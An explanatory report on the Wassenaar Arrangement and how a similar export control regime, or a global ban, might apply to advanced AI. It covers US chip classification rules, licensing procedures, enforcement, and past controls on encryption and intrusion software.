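# A Wassenaar-style export control regime for AI, and whether a global ban on advanced AI could work

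## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and what would "a Wassenaar for AI" mean?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each state controls the export of those items under its own law, normally by requiring exporters to get a licence. The group is named after the Dutch town where diplomats negotiated it, began work in 1996 and has its headquarters in Vienna. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists members including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

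"A Wassenaar for AI" means applying similar export controls to what advanced AI needs, especially specialised chips, and perhaps to finished models too. A global ban is a much stronger idea, because it would forbid everyone, at home and abroad, to build AI beyond some level of capability. It is a different kind of rule rather than a stricter version of export controls. The difference is easiest to see from how the existing Arrangement works and what it replaced.

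### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods out of communist countries. By the end it had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and at first its members kept its existence secret. According to Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, the United States decided to disclose it in 1953 because of complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share.

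CoCom's officials met in Paris, where they set the technical specifications of goods on three lists (industrial, atomic energy and munitions) and ruled on exceptions. They decided by consensus, so any member could block another's sale of a listed item, such as a French firm's sale of a machine tool to a buyer in Warsaw. The United States was the member most likely to object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006). France, Britain and West Germany often cared more about making the sale. CoCom could not enforce its decisions itself, so it relied on each member's export laws and on how hard that member's officials worked to enforce them.

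CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 1993 its 17 members agreed to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its control lists nationally while they negotiated a successor under the working name "New Forum". They disagreed over whether to admit Russia. The United States objected as long as Russia was selling weapons to Iran, while other members were unwilling to start without Russia. The Congressional Research Service dates the settlement to June 1995, when Russia agreed to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Russia joined the talks that September and became one of the 33 founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996.

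CoCom existed to deny goods to named adversaries. Its main target joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the new regime needed a different purpose. Under its founding rules, Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere by having suppliers be open with one another about what they sell. Borrowing terms from political science, Casey calls CoCom a "restricted" institution, meaning a closed circle with shared interests, and Wassenaar "conditionally open", meaning that any state may apply if it meets published criteria. Wassenaar's members therefore include states whose security interests conflict.

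### The rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), has nine short sections, and its core has hardly changed since. It requires members to control everything on two lists. The Munitions List covers 22 categories of equipment designed for military use. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has more than 1,000 items, according to the Arrangement's secretariat, in nine categories ranging from special materials to aerospace, including electronics and computers. Two annexes list the dual-use items that members regard as sensitive and very sensitive. Experts revise the lists every year. In 2025 they updated the entries on lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

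Not all members accept that they must control every item on the list. In a footnote to the 2014 text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), Russia and Ukraine say they view the list as a reference list to help them choose which goods to control. France took the same position until 2009, when it asked the other members to remove its name from the footnote.

Members take all collective decisions by consensus, including changes to the lists and the admission of new states. One government can therefore keep an item off the lists, as Russia has reportedly done with emerging technologies. But each member decides for itself whether to approve a particular export. This is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", a principle that officials call national discretion. Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's members therefore cannot veto one another's sales.

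Members must instead share information with each other. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a sensitive laser to a buyer outside the group, it must tell the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30, naming the item, the quantity, the buyer and the reason. Italy can still approve the same sale, which the trade calls "undercutting". The only consequence is that Italy must notify the other members, again within 60 days, if it licenses an essentially identical transaction within three years of Germany's refusal. American delegates proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked it.

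Members report refusals for less sensitive dual-use items only in aggregate, twice a year. They report approvals only for the sensitive items, also in aggregate, and the suggested contents of these reports include the destination country but not the buyer. Members report deliveries of major weapons, from tanks to portable anti-aircraft missiles, in a separate exchange every six months. All of these reports cover exports to states outside the group, and members do not have to report sales to each other. The whole exchange is confidential.

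Wassenaar's administration is correspondingly light. A plenary of all members normally meets once a year, three standing bodies of officials prepare its decisions, and a small secretariat in Vienna supports them. The nine sections give no one the right to inspect a factory or audit a licensing office, and they set no penalty for a member that ignores the rules. A government that wants to know more about a particular transfer can ask through diplomatic channels. The secretariat describes the group's decisions as "politically binding", while the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, classes Wassenaar with the "voluntary, nonbinding arrangements". Both descriptions are fair, because a government that breaks its commitments embarrasses itself but does not violate a treaty.

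### Chips, compute and weights

To apply this pattern to AI, governments would first have to decide what to put on the list. Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The finished model consists of these weights, so anyone who has the file containing them and enough chips to run it can use the model.

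Training takes place on specialised chips, thousands of them working together in a data centre. The computing power that goes into it is known as compute, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

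A laboratory with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. This assumes that the chips average 40 per cent of their maximum speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. Limiting the number of chips therefore limits how fast a laboratory can accumulate compute, but the total also depends on how long the run lasts.

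The standard measure for describing such chips in a control list is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. The imaginary laboratory's chips, if they reach their speed on 16-bit numbers, have a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The European Union requires an export licence for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and its latest revision lowers the threshold to 1,600 for data-centre chips with enough performance per square millimetre, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). EU governments agreed on these entries outside Wassenaar's consensus procedure.

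Chips suit export controls because they are physical objects. Making them takes an extremely complicated factory, and a chip in use in one building can't be in use in another. Inspectors can count chips at the factory gate, at the port, or in the rack. Some are still diverted, and customers abroad can rent their computing power over a network without possessing any. The other ingredients are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. Training data is also a set of files, much of it drawn from the public internet. A better training method may be just a paragraph in a paper or an idea that an engineer takes to a new job. Wassenaar's lists do cover software and technology, and its members have adopted guidance on transfers that involve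 no physical shipment, but it is unclear whether such controls could keep an AI model from spreading.

### Two kinds of rule, three rungs

An export control restricts transfers between countries but leaves each state free to build whatever it can at home. Wassenaar's rules concern what members sell to others, and members take the freedom to build for granted. When they consider an applicant, one of the things they ask is whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment.

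A capability ban prohibits building AI at or near a stated level anywhere, including inside the states that agree to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a similar ban. Its parties may not make or keep chemical weapons, and they admit international inspectors to check that they comply.

An export control can have some of the effect of a ban on a state that cannot make its own advanced chips, because a supplier that refuses to sell to that state limits what it can build at home. The control has no such effect on states that make their own chips or on the suppliers.

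Three possible arrangements, from loosest to strictest, are coordinated export controls, a common regime with reporting, and a verified ban. We can use the laboratory with the 20,000 chips to compare what each would cover if we assume that its country made all of those chips itself and belongs to whichever agreement is in force.

Under coordinated export controls, governments put the same chips on their lists and each licenses its own exports. The controls don't apply to the 100-day training run because no chip crosses a border. The laboratory therefore needs no licence, and its government has nothing to notify. The laboratory would need a licence from its own government to send a thousand of its chips to a partner in a country outside the group. Under Wassenaar's terms, that government may grant the licence even if another member has just refused an identical shipment.

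A common regime with reporting would also require members to tell each other about large concentrations of chips, or large training runs, in their own territory. Wassenaar has no such requirement, since its members report only on exports. The laboratory would now declare 20,000 chips and roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its government would pass the figures on. Other governments might object, or speed up their own programmes in response, but the run would still go ahead. If the laboratory declared 2,000 chips instead of 20,000, the other members would have no right to inspect.

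A verified ban would make the training run itself unlawful if it came too close to the forbidden level, even if every chip was made domestically. The other parties would need a way to check compliance, perhaps through inspectors in the data centre or devices on the chips that record how much work they do. The ban would not restrict the laboratory's work below the forbidden level. It would not restrict trade either, unless the parties added export controls to keep chips away from states that had refused to sign.

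Which countries must consent also depends on how ambitious the scheme is. If a few countries make nearly all the advanced chips, they can coordinate export controls among themselves and restrict buyers who never agreed to the controls. A reporting regime needs governments that are willing to tell rivals about their own laboratories. A ban has to bind the states that are furthest ahead, which are the ones that could build the banned systems and would give up the most by signing.

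## How does a dual-use export control work in practice?

Each government that agrees to a control list applies it through its own licensing office, one shipment at a time. In the United States, which wrote most of the early rules on AI chips, the office for dual-use goods is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Suppose an American distributor wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to a cloud-computing company in Shanghai. Before shipping them, it has to work out how the chips are legally classified, where they are going, who will use them and for what.

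### Finding the item on the list

The distributor begins with the Commerce Control List, which includes Wassenaar's nine dual-use categories and adds items that the United States controls on its own. Each category has five parts. In category 3, electronics, part A lists equipment and components, including chips, and part B lists the machines for making and testing them. Part C covers materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings used in chip factories. Part D covers software, and part E covers "technology", meaning the know-how for developing, producing or using the items in the other parts. If a government controlled only finished chips, a buyer could still acquire the machines, design software or know-how to make them.

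The H200 falls under entry 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. The entry lists the reasons for control (regional stability and anti-terrorism), the destinations that require a licence, the available exceptions, and the technical parameters. The exception that lets exporters send low-value shipments of many electronic goods without a licence does not cover these chips. One note excludes slower chips if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so marketing can affect whether a chip is controlled.

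A listed chip may also be part of another product. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the chip entry, it added paragraphs to nine other entries, for goods such as computers and encryption equipment, to cover products that reach the same performance. A year later it confirmed that a software key has the same classification as the program it unlocks.

### Measuring the chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, for which BIS set exact formulas in 2023:

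TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion ordinary operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP, and must ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only the area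 of logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors counts.

Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, has a published peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.7 MacTOPS, on a die of 814 mm²:

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,800

performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which implies about 16,000 TPP per chip, close to the H100's 15,800. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800.

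Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It reaches 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 74 MacTOPS. Analysts generally take it to be an H100 die with much of the processor switched off, which would give:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

A data-centre chip is on the 2023 list if it meets any of four tests:

| Test | H100 | H20 |
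|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Meets it | Falls short |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Meets it | Density too low |
| TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800, density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | Above the range | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | Above the range | Density too low by 0.3 |

The H20 is not on the list, but it would be if its TPP were just over 1 per cent higher. Nvidia would then have had to notify BIS before selling the chip to China and wait 25 days for a response.

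BIS introduced the density test because buyers could otherwise have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each have a slightly higher combined TPP than an H100, but each is below the 4,800 threshold. To keep such a chip off the 2023 list, its designer would have to spread the circuits over more than 2,500 mm² of silicon (4,000 ÷ 1.6), about three times the area of the largest die that factories can print in one exposure.

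When a control is defined by technical parameters, an exporter can classify a chip from its data sheet, the same test applies to companies that don't exist yet, and officials in different countries should get the same answer. But manufacturers can design chips around the thresholds, which capture only part of what makes a chip useful. The original 2022 rule combined processing speed with the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that had slower connections but nearly the same processor. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023, after learning that some unlisted chips could train AI models almost as well as listed ones.

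Nvidia then gave the H20 about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth (4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read stored data, and it often limits how fast a trained model can produce text. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H100 for training models but quite good for running them. Neither of the 2023 formulas measured this difference.

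### Destination, buyer and purpose

Once the distributor has classified its H200s, it checks the destination. The licence requirement for these chips covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), until BIS added five more in a November 2026 rule that also restricts remote access. China is in BIS's group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, so it would still apply if the Shanghai company had the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Paris.

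Next the distributor checks the buyer's name against BIS's lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names companies and other parties that the US government believes are acting, or are likely to act, against its security or foreign policy interests. BIS added 142 names to it in 2025. A listed company can still receive goods if BIS grants a licence, and how often it does so depends on the administration. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, it granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration, mostly for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei. From April to December 2025 it granted 16 new ones. The report is openly partisan and compares nine months with four years, but the shorter period explains little of the difference.

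The distributor must also consider what the buyer will do with the goods. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. For example, an exporter of ordinary pumps needs a licence if it knows that they are for a missile programme. Similar controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, military users in certain countries, and Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Exporters cannot avoid "knowledge" by refusing to ask. BIS publishes lists of "red flags", meaning circumstances that suggest an improper buyer, use or destination, and expects companies to resolve them before shipping. Exporters therefore do much of the investigating, since they know most about the order, although they also have an interest in making the sale.

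BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for specified exports and so settles the question of what the exporter knows. The letter takes effect without a public rule and binds only the company that receives it. In April 2025 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, although the chip was below every threshold in the 2023 rule. The annual report presents the restriction as one of the year's achievements, but its chronological list of new rules has no entry for the H20. BIS also sent a letter to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026.

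These letters let officials act within days when a manufacturer has designed around a threshold. They also make the thresholds less reliable for companies that plan products years ahead. Competitors of a company that receives a letter may not know that the rules have changed for it.

### When the goods are already abroad, or never leave

US export law continues to apply to the H200s after they reach Shanghai. The buyer needs permission from BIS to resell them to a company in Russia or transfer them to another user inside China. The law can stop applying to an American chip when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a product in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value, but BIS has removed this exemption for some sensitive uses.

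An export can also happen entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip-production technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats the disclosure as an export to China. Officials call this a deemed export, and the employer may need a licence before the engineer shares the technology. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. Universities can therefore teach foreign students, but the controls cannot stop a training method from spreading once its inventors have published it.

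The most far-reaching tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. For example, BIS can require a licence for a chip designed and made in Taiwan, even if it never enters the United States, if the chip meets the parameters of 3A090 and came from a factory whose essential equipment depends on specified US technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such equipment.

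The United States has several foreign direct product rules, each covering a particular combination of goods, destinations and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two in October 2022 for advanced computing items and supercomputers. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same approach to certain foreign chipmaking machines. These include machines whose only link to the United States is a component, such as a chip, whose manufacturer needed US technology to make it.

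A foreign direct product rule departs greatly from Wassenaar's national discretion, because a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence even if its own government has no objection to the sale. The United States can thus get some of the effect of a multilateral agreement without negotiating one. But this power lasts only as long as foreign factories depend on American tools, and using it gives them a reason to look for replacements. It also hasn't produced uniform controls. According to the annual report, allies' rules on chipmaking equipment still differ from American ones.

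### The application and the January 2026 rule

The distributor needs a licence for its H200s, so it applies to BIS online. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the official timetable. BIS has nine days for an initial review and can then refer the application to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

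Officials can approve the application, deny it or return it without action. They often approve a sale on conditions, for example that the buyer may not resell the goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials from the other departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that it had removed conditions that were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

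The outcome depends heavily on which review policy officials apply. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no stated default and gives officials the most discretion.

Until January 2026, the distributor's application would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The rule took effect on 15 January, the day the bureau published it, because US law exempts such rules from the usual public comment period. The chips stayed on the control list and still needed a licence, but the distributor now had a realistic chance of getting one.

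To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had begun to measure memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 attractive. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, based on its manufacturer's figures, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above a product it wanted to include.

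A volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the volume US customers have received for domestic use. If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau could receive 200,000, enough for ten data centres with 20,000 chips each. The cap is expressed in units in the rule's introduction and in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) in its binding text, but the two measures give the same result if all the chips are identical. The cap rises with cumulative US sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's computing power. The distributor must also certify that the exports will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for US customers.

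The rule requires detailed information about the buyer. The Shanghai company has to describe its physical security and how it vets its own customers. The distributor must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and confirm that no military or weapons-related user will have access. If the company rents out computing power, the distributor must also verify that the company will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. A hardware licence can therefore also restrict the AI models that customers build with the hardware.

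Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, and confirm that it matches the specifications in the application. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore go through the United States before they can go to China under this policy. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. So does a Chinese company's application for chips to use in a data centre in Malaysia, even though the company might get the same chips for a data centre in China.

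The laboratory can establish that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it six months later. To find that out, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the distributor and what its own officers can learn after delivery.

### The people who check

Officers can visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or afterwards to check that the goods are where they should be. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly six checks for every hundred applications. A single licence may cover many shipments. In China, American officers need the government's cooperation to make a visit.

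Penalties are meant to make up for the low chance of a visit. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million the year before. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. Because a few large cases can dominate the totals, they are a poor measure of how many violations go undetected. Evidence on chip smuggling suggests that some do.

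The number of people available for licensing has barely changed in a decade. GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 403 in 2013, but more than half of the new positions went to an office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. Export Administration, the branch that reviews licences and writes the rules, grew from 217 positions to 218. Across BIS, 52 positions were vacant. The 2025 caseload works out to about 140 applications for each of Export Administration's 218 positions, and many of those employees do other work. GAO also found that BIS had made no comprehensive workforce plan since 2016, before any of the AI chip controls existed.

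Staffing appears to have worsened since then. In a July letter to BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put staff losses at roughly 20 per cent, although the letter's wording refers to the whole Commerce Department. BIS has promised more enforcement personnel.

Licensing has slowed even as the number of processed applications has fallen. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. BIS calls this expeditious, citing the 90-day limit and a 43-day government shutdown. But these averages exclude applications that are still pending, some of which have waited one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's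 *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by a lobby group whose members want faster approvals.

Staff shortages may not be the main cause of the delays. One current and two former BIS employees, speaking anonymously in *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026), said the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application because he fears making a wrong decision. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and now works at CSIS, blames turnover and leaders who are unsure whether to put national security or sales first. For the distributor, a year without an answer can have the same effect as a refusal, whatever the published review policy.

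## How well has the Wassenaar Arrangement worked?

Wassenaar's members do not publish the sales they refuse, so nobody outside their governments can count the dangerous shipments the Arrangement has stopped. The control lists and much of the argument about particular entries are public. Members have struggled most with software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and with new technologies on which Russia and the Western members disagree. A control regime for AI would face both problems.

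### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War it was mainly a tool of armies and diplomats, and CoCom's members restricted its export. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell it too, but the US government let them export it freely only in a weak form, usually with 40-bit keys. Trying every 40-bit key takes about 1.1 trillion attempts, and each extra bit doubles the work. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, made one version with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for foreigners. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a message from the foreign version in eight days, mostly with about 120 ordinary workstations.

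Strong encryption had already left the country by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and users soon copied it abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether he had illegally exported a munition for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict the export of books.

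Wassenaar began work that July with encryption on its dual-use list. It also had a large exemption, the General Software Note, for software in the public domain or sold over the counter. The United States refused to apply the exemption to encryption, which put American companies at a disadvantage. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members to withdraw the over-the-counter exemption for encryption and set limits by key length instead. Products with keys of up to 56 bits needed no licence, and the limit for mass-market products was 64 bits. The stronger encryption that customers wanted remained controlled. Five months before the change, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

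Wassenaar's 64-bit encryption limit lasted two years. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers who couldn't get an American product had many alternatives. The US government relented in January 2000 and let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Wassenaar's members dropped their limit that December.

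The lists still reflect this dispute. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) reproduces the General Software Note for EU exporters, and the note's over-the-counter exemption still excludes "information security" software, although a separate note now exempts most mass-market encryption. The exemption for software in the public domain has no such exclusion, so the lists do not stop anyone from publishing strong encryption code. This exemption also matters to AI developers who publish their models' weights.

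The controls did keep the encryption in popular products weak for most of a decade, because large companies had too much to lose by breaking the law. Intelligence agencies presumably read more foreign messages as a result, though how many more is secret. Many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption after the controls ended. In March 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack, known as FREAK, that tricked browsers into using it, and American users were as exposed to the attack as anyone else.

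### Intrusion software

The US government's proposed export controls on security software originated in the Arab Spring of 2011, when activists discovered that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the British and French governments negotiated two additions to Wassenaar's dual-use list in 2013, one covering systems for monitoring internet traffic and the other covering "intrusion software".

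The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections, and it must either extract data from the device or alter a program's normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside. Spyware on a dissident's phone meets both conditions.

The entry controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop intrusion software. For example, a company would need a licence to export the console a police force uses to direct spyware on its targets' phones. The entry did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller who unknowingly carried an infected phone across a border needed no licence. A note also excluded debuggers and tools for taking programs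 apart to see how they work. The traffic-monitoring entry was narrower because it covered only products that performed every function on a list.

The control on intrusion software caused trouble because people who defend computers write much the same code as people who attack them. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a browser usually proves it with an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control. The exploit can meet the definition of intrusion software, in which case the researcher's explanation of how to build it counts as technology for developing intrusion software. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies complained that the definition also covered some of their protective products, which hook into a system and modify its code.

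The entry did affect some of its intended targets. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to buyers including the US National Security Agency, announced it would now supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

In 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft of the controls, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The draft would have removed nearly all the usual licence exceptions, including the one for mass-market software, but kept one for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS interpreted "technology" to include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Applicants would have had to explain what their product could do and, if BIS asked, hand over the relevant source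 code.

BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it proposed a presumption of denial for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. Newly discovered flaws, which defenders most urgently need to discuss, would therefore have faced the strictest review.

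Suppose an engineer in Texas found such a flaw in a German company's software. She could have needed one licence to send the company a working exploit and notes explaining it, and another to discuss it with an Indian colleague at the next desk. She would not have needed a licence to post the same material on the internet, where criminals could read it, because published information was exempt. The flaw would have stayed open for weeks while officials considered her application under BIS's 90-day timetable.

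BIS conceded in the proposal that it did not know what the impact would be. It asked for public comments, though US law did not require it to. Security companies, independent researchers and the EFF objected in large numbers. Privacy International had campaigned to restrict exports of surveillance tools, but even its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) found the protections for research neither strong nor clear. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

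The withdrawal did not change the international entry, which the United States had committed to applying. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that American negotiators would try to remove the intrusion-software controls from Wassenaar's list. That December they failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the controls. Because any change to the list requires consensus, correcting a bad entry is as hard as adding a good one.

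The Americans succeeded a year later, with security experts advising their delegation. In the 2017 text, the members replaced software designed to "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software with software for its "command and control", which describes a spyware console much better than a researcher's tools. They also exempted updates authorised by a system's owner or operator, and technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Hinck welcomed the exemptions but doubted that they would help legitimate products unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

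BIS adopted controls on this basis in October 2021, almost eight years after the members agreed to the entry. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin, describes them as complex. They restrict exports to certain countries and governments, and exports for malicious purposes, but broadly permit legitimate security work.

It is doubtful that Wassenaar's entry on spyware has reduced abuse by governments. The EU has had the entry on its control list since 2015, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with exporting spyware to Turkey without a licence. But a licence requirement restrains a company only if its government is willing to refuse licences. Israel isn't a member of Wassenaar, though its law automatically adopts the controls. Its defence ministry licensed NSO Group to sell the spyware Pegasus to foreign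 governments, and researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

### Russia's veto

In the argument over intrusion software, most governments roughly agreed on what they wanted but had drafted the rule badly. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, members have disagreed about whom the controls should serve. Western governments want to restrict quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and Russia is one of the countries they least want to have them.

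The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list, but that the export control regimes still made incremental updates in 2025. The claim in Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since its invasion of Ukraine is therefore a little too strong. The talks are confidential, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia blocked or whether other members welcomed the vetoes. The European Commission (2025), in the explanatory memorandum to its update of the EU list, attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Commission is not a neutral source, but every EU government except that of Cyprus took part in the talks.

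The veto does little for Russia's supply of chips, because EU sanctions forbid the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, according to the National Law Review (2026), and the EU can add items to that list without the Arrangement's agreement. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from late 2024, suggests that Russia has other motives, since membership gives it international status and a way to ensure that the Arrangement is not directed against it, as the founding rules promise.

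The other members cannot remove Russia. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and CSIS notes that any such decision would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Trying to expel Russia might also drive out governments on reasonable terms with Moscow, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" arrangement.

Even an uncontroversial addition to the control lists can take up to three years, partly because the plenary normally meets only once a year. It didn't meet during the pandemic, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the 2022 plenary as the first since 2019. By comparison, BIS replaced its first AI chip thresholds within about a year.

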